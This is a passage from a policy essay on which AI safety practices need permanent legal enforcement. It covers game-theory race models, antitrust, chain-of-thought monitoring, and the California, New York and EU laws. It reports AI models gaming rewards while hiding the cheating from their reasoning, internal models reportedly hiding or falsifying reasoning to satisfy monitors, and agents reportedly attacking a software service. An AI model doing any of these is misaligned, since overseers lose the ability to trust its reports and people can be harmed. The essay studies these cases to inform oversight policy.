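- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still risky.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

Firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would help make a pause effective, but they would also prove that an agreement existed. A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards agreements that address catastrophic AI risks, but the possibility of years of lawsuits and triple damages could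 still deter companies from agreeing to a pause.

The proposed remedies are safe harbours, rules that protect certain kinds of cooperation from prosecution. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors until 2024, and have opened an inquiry into new ones. Felstead wants them to explain when a safety pause would get the more lenient treatment. An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), proposed legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Any protection would have to be narrow enough that companies could not use it to hide ordinary collusion.

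Congress could also require developers to stop at certain thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, which gives a temporary law an advantage over a joint commitment. If developers kept a practice after the law expired because each found it worthwhile, they would need no agreement and would run little legal risk. Audits are much safer legally than pauses, because hiring an auditor doesn't by itself limit what a company sells.

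### Punishing only broken promises

A voluntary commitment can have penalties if companies accept them when they sign. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) add this option to the race model in which unsafe teams develop faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Before a race, two teams can each promise to be safe. A team that breaks its promise is punished by having its development slowed, but one that openly refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

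Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60 percent risk of a setback. With the paper's other figures, two safe teams earn about 51 each per round, and two unsafe teams about 31. Without punishment, a team that breaks its promise while the other keeps it earns 61, so both are tempted to cheat. In one version, the honest team can cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 by reducing its own from 1 to 0.7. The honest team then still wins the race, so the other team no longer gains by cheating.

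Refusing to sign doesn't help a team either, because teams that would keep a promise are careful only with partners who have made one. They take risks too against a team that refuses, and both get a payoff of 31. This arrangement resembles the clauses in company frameworks, except that here a penalty also protects teams that cooperate.

Safety prevails in the simulations when the danger is high enough to justify it. When the danger is so low that everyone would be better off taking risks, most teams refuse to promise safety and nobody punishes them. A rule that punished all unsafe teams would make them too cautious in that case. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing. But if punishing a cheat slows an honest team as much as it slows the cheat, some cheats survive.

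The model depends on teams competing in pairs. A real developer uses the same AI models to compete with all its rivals, so it can't adjust its safeguards for each one. If one of ten developers refuses to sign, the other nine must either relax their own safeguards or let it benefit from their caution. Han and colleagues expect similar results in larger groups, but leave group commitments to future work.

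Every promise in the model also has the same content, while AI companies write their own promises. California can already fine large developers for violating their own published frameworks, which is close to the penalty Han and colleagues have in mind. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by keeping its promises, or by weakening them before publication, for example by changing "will" to "may".

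## Which AI safety problems need permanent enforcement?

AI developers have kept up some voluntary safety practices and weakened others. Five questions can help a legislature predict which practices would outlast a temporary law and which need permanent enforcement, meaning monitoring and penalties with no planned end. The questions come from the models and cases already described, but nobody has tested them as a set, so the answers are judgements.

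### Five questions about a safety practice

The most important factor is whether a developer gains from following the practice once the others do. In the audit example, this determined whether the audits continued after the two-year law expired.

Rivals also need to see a breach in time to respond. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends Han's model of an AI race with private regulators that can catch unsafe firms and slow them down. Suppose unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 40 percent risk of a setback that wipes out their earnings. In the time a safe race takes, a firm that is unsafe against a safe rival wins an average of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 prizes, while two safe firms win an average of 0.5 each. If the regulator catches an unsafe firm with probability *q* and stops it completely, the unsafe firm's average falls to 0.9 × (1 − *q*). Leaving aside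 the cost of precautions, staying safe is the better choice when *q* is above 44 percent. If the inspections end, being unsafe becomes the better choice again.

A legislature should also ask whether a single breach can cause the harm. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 5 percent chance of a lapse each year, and audits would end if four or more lapsed in the same year. The chance of that is 0.1 percent, while the chance that at least one lapses is 40 percent. Audits can therefore continue after an occasional lapse, but a single lapse in a safeguard against engineered viruses may be enough to cause the harm.

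Developers may gain more from breaching a norm as models become more capable. For example, if audits cost 6 and their cost rises by 20 percent a year while the benefit stays at 10, the cost exceeds the benefit after three years, at 10.4. The norm then ends even though no one has made a mistake.

Outsiders and new entrants may ignore the norm altogether. A newcomer that refuses audits only slightly reduces the value of other developers' audits, but one that publishes a model able to help build a weapon causes harm on its own, however careful the others are.

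The table applies the five questions to eight practices. A question mark shows where the evidence is thin.

| Practice | Does it pay once others comply? | Can rivals see a breach in time? | Can one breach cause the harm? | Does the gain from a breach grow with capability? | Can outsiders undermine it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common formats for safety and incident reports | Yes, readers can compare reports | Yes, if reports are public | No | Little | Only large ones | A temporary push |
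| Not penalising a model's written reasoning | Probably, since developers learn about their own models (?) | Only if the developer tells them | Not at once (?) | Probably (?) | Partly | A temporary push and permanent disclosure |
| Shared testing tools | Yes, they share costs and get comparable results (?) | Yes, if results are public | No | Somewhat, as old tests stop working (?) | Partly | A temporary subsidy, then upkeep |
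| Outside audits | If customers or insurers reward them (?) | Yes, but not a poor-quality audit | Rarely | Yes, if audits delay releases | Partly | A temporary mandate and permanent disclosure |
| Securing model weights | Partly, since theft also hurts the owner | Often only after a theft (?) | Yes | Probably (?) | Yes | Permanent enforcement |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse | Partly, through reputation and liability | Often, by testing released models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanent enforcement |
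| Disclosure and control of internal-only models | Little | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanent enforcement |
| Slowing development | Disputed | Only with inspections | Yes, by restarting the race | Yes | Yes | Permanent verification, probably with penalties |

### Reports, tests and audits

Agreeing on a common format for safety reports is close to a pure coordination problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on independent outside testing for the first three. If competitors used the same headings and measures, customers and regulators could easily compare their models, and a company that kept its own format would look as if it had something to hide.

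Outsiders also notice quickly when a report is missing. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, apparently breaking its promises to governments.

The duty to report incidents should be permanent, because a developer that reports its own accident risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while its competitors get most of the benefit of learning what went wrong. A temporary law could establish a common reporting form, which takes little effort to use and would make reports easier to share. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

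Shared testing tools are expensive to build and cheap to copy, which suits a temporary subsidy. If a good test costs 10 units to build, ten developers spend 100 building their own, but little more than 10 if they share one. But somebody has to replace the tests as models learn to recognise them, and each developer would prefer that somebody else paid. There is little direct evidence on how long developers maintain such tools without outside funding.

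The case for audits depends on whether customers, insurers or investors reward companies for having them, which nobody seems to have measured. Audits can also continue while their quality falls. Bova and colleagues show how a government could cause this by paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. If companies know a regulator is good, they behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then has no reason to keep investing in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found. To do this, the government needs enough expertise of its own to discover what they missed.

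### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. One practice that follows is never to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because a model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat may learn to cheat without writing about it.

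Google described an accident of this kind in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

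If those signs track the amount of cheating, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent cases rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the shift to silent cheating.

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward system in about 8 percent of training episodes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that the same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. One commenter argued that the error was harmless because the affected tasks were mostly office work and computer use, where the reasoning shouldn't affect the score. Someone replied that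 a grader could still have penalised a model for stating that it intended to cheat.

Avoiding such errors is cheap. The post estimates that a reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 is almost certain to include at least one. (An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, which such a sample would probably miss.)

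A developer has good reason to run these checks whatever its rivals do, because it needs few resources to do so and learns when its own models cheat. A temporary measure could make the checks routine. But rivals can't see when a developer skips them, and the public knows about both accidents only because the companies disclosed them. Permanent disclosure would help, as would an auditor with access to the training records.

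The practice could also survive but lose its value. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. It predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening in the unreleased models it has tested. A company could gain an advantage from a model that does most of its reasoning without writing it down, even if the company never penalises written reasoning.

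This pressure would ease if developers could keep reasoning readable with less loss of performance. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. They tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. If the method also works on the largest models without making them much less capable, the norm would be easier to sustain.

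### Stolen weights and weapons

Model weights are valuable, so a company would pay for some security against theft even without a law. But it doesn't pay for the harm a thief might do with the model. Suppose better security costs a developer 6 units and prevents losses worth 3 to the company and 20 to everyone else. The security is worthwhile for society, but the developer won't buy it, even if all its competitors do. Wang and colleagues found that companies publish too little about their security for outsiders to judge how good it is.

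Safeguards against weapons misuse are easier to observe, because outsiders can try to get a released model to help with a dangerous task. But they still need permanent enforcement. A developer loses customers if its safeguards also refuse legitimate questions from biologists, and somebody who wants to build a weapon needs only one unprotected model. If a developer publishes such a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them, so punishment by competitors would come too late.

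### Models that never leave the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about a growing problem at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, and some think training should stop.

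The sources are anonymous, so the article is better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Keeping a model internal also removes most of the outside pressure on its developer. Customers can't refuse to buy it, outside researchers can't test it, and a law that requires a report before release may never apply. The company can still use the model to write code and design its successor. As the model improves, the company therefore gains more by using it with fewer restrictions, while an escaped model could hurt people everywhere. Several employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, as one would expect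 in a prisoner's dilemma.

Outsiders may not learn of a breach for months. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in November, reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and that independent researchers had discovered this only recently. OpenAI did announce in August that its then-unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), but the company decided when to tell the public.

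Monitoring these models may become harder even for their developers. Axios's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy monitors. A company could therefore miss a problem and sincerely report that it had found none. An inspector who reads only the company's summary would miss it too, so permanent inspections should include independent tests of the model and access to records of what it did.

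Slowing development has the least certain payoffs of the eight practices. Even companies that prefer to slow down together would need continuing inspections, because a company that secretly pulls ahead can undo the agreement. In September 2026, the legislators behind the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They said that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act, but that the framework should not replace government action (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). A voluntary agreement could therefore start the slowdown while legislators prepare lasting inspections.

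### Three binding laws

Some permanent duties already exist. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law starts in 2027. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the parts of the EU AI Act on general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
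|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Register with the state; publish a safety framework and reports on models | Document every model; for the most capable, test them, reduce serious risks and secure them |
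| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

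In both states, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that smaller frontier developers must still publish reports on their models and report critical incidents. These requirements matter because a small company can also train a dangerous model.

The EU's maximum fines can be far larger than the states'. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts New York's maximum for repeat violations at $3 million. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. The EU could fine a company that earned this much over a full year up to $1.95 billion, about 650 times New York's maximum. The state fines could be enough to make companies file reports, but only a fine on the European scale could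 exceed the profit from skipping an expensive safeguard.

New York has only begun hiring staff to enforce its law. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The EU has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. None of the three laws therefore has a long enough record to judge how well it works.

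Of the three, California's law deals most directly with internal models, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using them. The EU Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a US company uses only for its own research. However, the EU can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the market, which California's law does not allow the state to do.

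Developers also have limited means of seeing whether their rivals comply. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so rival developers may not learn of a breach that has been reported to the state. Similarly, under the EU's code of practice, developers report to the EU's AI Office on how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Confidential reports let officials act, but they do little to reassure competitors that everyone is following a norm.

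Some of these duties could safely lapse one day. Once customers expect safety reports in a common format, a law no longer needs to prescribe their headings. The duty to publish a framework could also end if insurers and large customers demanded one. The requirements to report incidents, summarize internal risks and secure the most capable models should stay, because companies gain by neglecting them and outsiders can't easily tell when they do. A ban on false statements should stay too, since readers can't trust published reports if developers can lie in them.

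### Rules aimed at the wrong company

A permanent law can also reduce safety if it covers only the companies that build products on a general-purpose AI system. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of such a system and a specialist that adapts it. The two share the revenue, and each can pay to make the product safer.

Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without a law, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3. If a law requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 1.8, the developer can save money by adding nothing. The specialist then adds all 1.8 units, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. The developer earns 3.6 and the specialist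 only 0.36.

A law that covers both companies can benefit both and still have to be permanent. If each has to add 1.2 units, safety rises to 2.4 and each earns 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36, more than without the law. But when the law ends, each company can save 0.44 by going back to 1 unit while losing only 0.40 in revenue. Both would do so and end up worse off than under the law.

### A temporary push with permanent disclosure

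A legislature can combine a temporary measure with a small permanent duty when practices benefit developers but are hard to observe. A subsidy or mandate first gets all ten developers to hire auditors, build testing teams and use a common format. When it expires, developers may stop these practices but must still disclose whether they have. The US subsidy for electronic health records had no comparable duty at first, and hospitals bought the systems but did not always share the records.

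Each developer could publish a short statement every quarter covering:

- whether it has had an outside audit, who did it and what the auditor could see;
- whether its training rewarded or penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning;
- how capable its strongest internal model is and what the company uses it for;
- any serious incident, including incidents that affected only the company itself.

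Details that would help a thief or a weapons maker could go to the regulator alone.

Frequent disclosure can support cooperation even when everyone shares the benefit of audits, because a developer that secretly drops its audit gains 5 a year only until the others find out and stop theirs. If they take three years to find out, the threat of losing their audits deters the developer only if the industry has at least an 82 percent chance each year of continuing in its current form. If they find out within a quarter, a chance of about 10 percent is enough.

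The fine for a false statement has to be large even though the duty is small. Hiding a dropped audit for a year is worth 5 to the developer, so if inspectors uncover half of all false statements, the fine must be above 10, which is more than the audit would have cost.

Audits under this arrangement would still depend on a legal duty, so they would not be strictly self-sustaining. But that duty is much lighter than a permanent audit mandate. Developers could drop an audit that has become useless, as long as they say so, and researchers could study what happens after the temporary mandate ends.

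Disclosure isn't enough where one breach can cause the harm. If a developer announces that it has removed its safeguards against biological weapons, competitors can respond only after the model is available. The permanent law therefore needs to let officials stop a release or a training run. It also needs inspectors who can check specific measures, such as limits on who can access the weights. Ballast tank requirements were easier to enforce than discharge limits because inspectors could check for the tanks.

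### The case against permanent rules

Former White House AI adviser David Sacks argues that a regulatory agency, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the offices that license American drivers, would make models wait in long queues for approval. He also thinks it would put the United States at a disadvantage to China and protect established companies from competition.

Requiring approval before a release causes delay, and the delay grows if the agency has too few staff. Disclosure rules cause less delay because a company can publish a statement without waiting for permission. Legislators could require approval only for the few models whose failure could cause mass deaths, and set a deadline for the agency's decision. However, officials who run out of time may approve a model they don't understand.

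Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, because labelling doesn't slow the training of a more capable model. A better reply is that some permanent rules help in a race. For example, protecting model weights makes it harder for a rival country to steal an American company's lead. Rules that slow development could give a rival an advantage, so the case for those depends on whether the rival will accept inspections too.

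The concern that rules favour established companies is also reasonable, since complying takes a smaller share of their income than of a newcomer's. Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a threshold. Kahn adds that food safety rules haven't stopped San Francisco from having more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model, and a market with about ten companies can lose competition much more easily. Revenue thresholds reduce the burden on newcomers, but a model is just as dangerous if a small company trains it. The rules on weapons and security should therefore depend on what a model can do.

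Rigidity may be the most serious problem. A threshold of 10^26 operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing, and it will catch harmless ones if most models eventually pass it. Bova and colleagues point out that governments often know little about a technology's risks until the technology is too established to change. Strict rules can then make companies too cautious, as in Han's other models. Bova and colleagues find that private regulators competing to meet government targets balance these dangers better than a government that regulates companies directly, but only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones.

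As with rules on audits, a technical body could keep the thresholds and tests up to date. The legislature could also review each duty regularly and test whether companies still need it, for example by suspending the prescribed format for safety reports and seeing whether developers keep using it. Suspending the rules on controlling internal models would be reckless, because a failure could cause harm before anyone outside the company knew about it.
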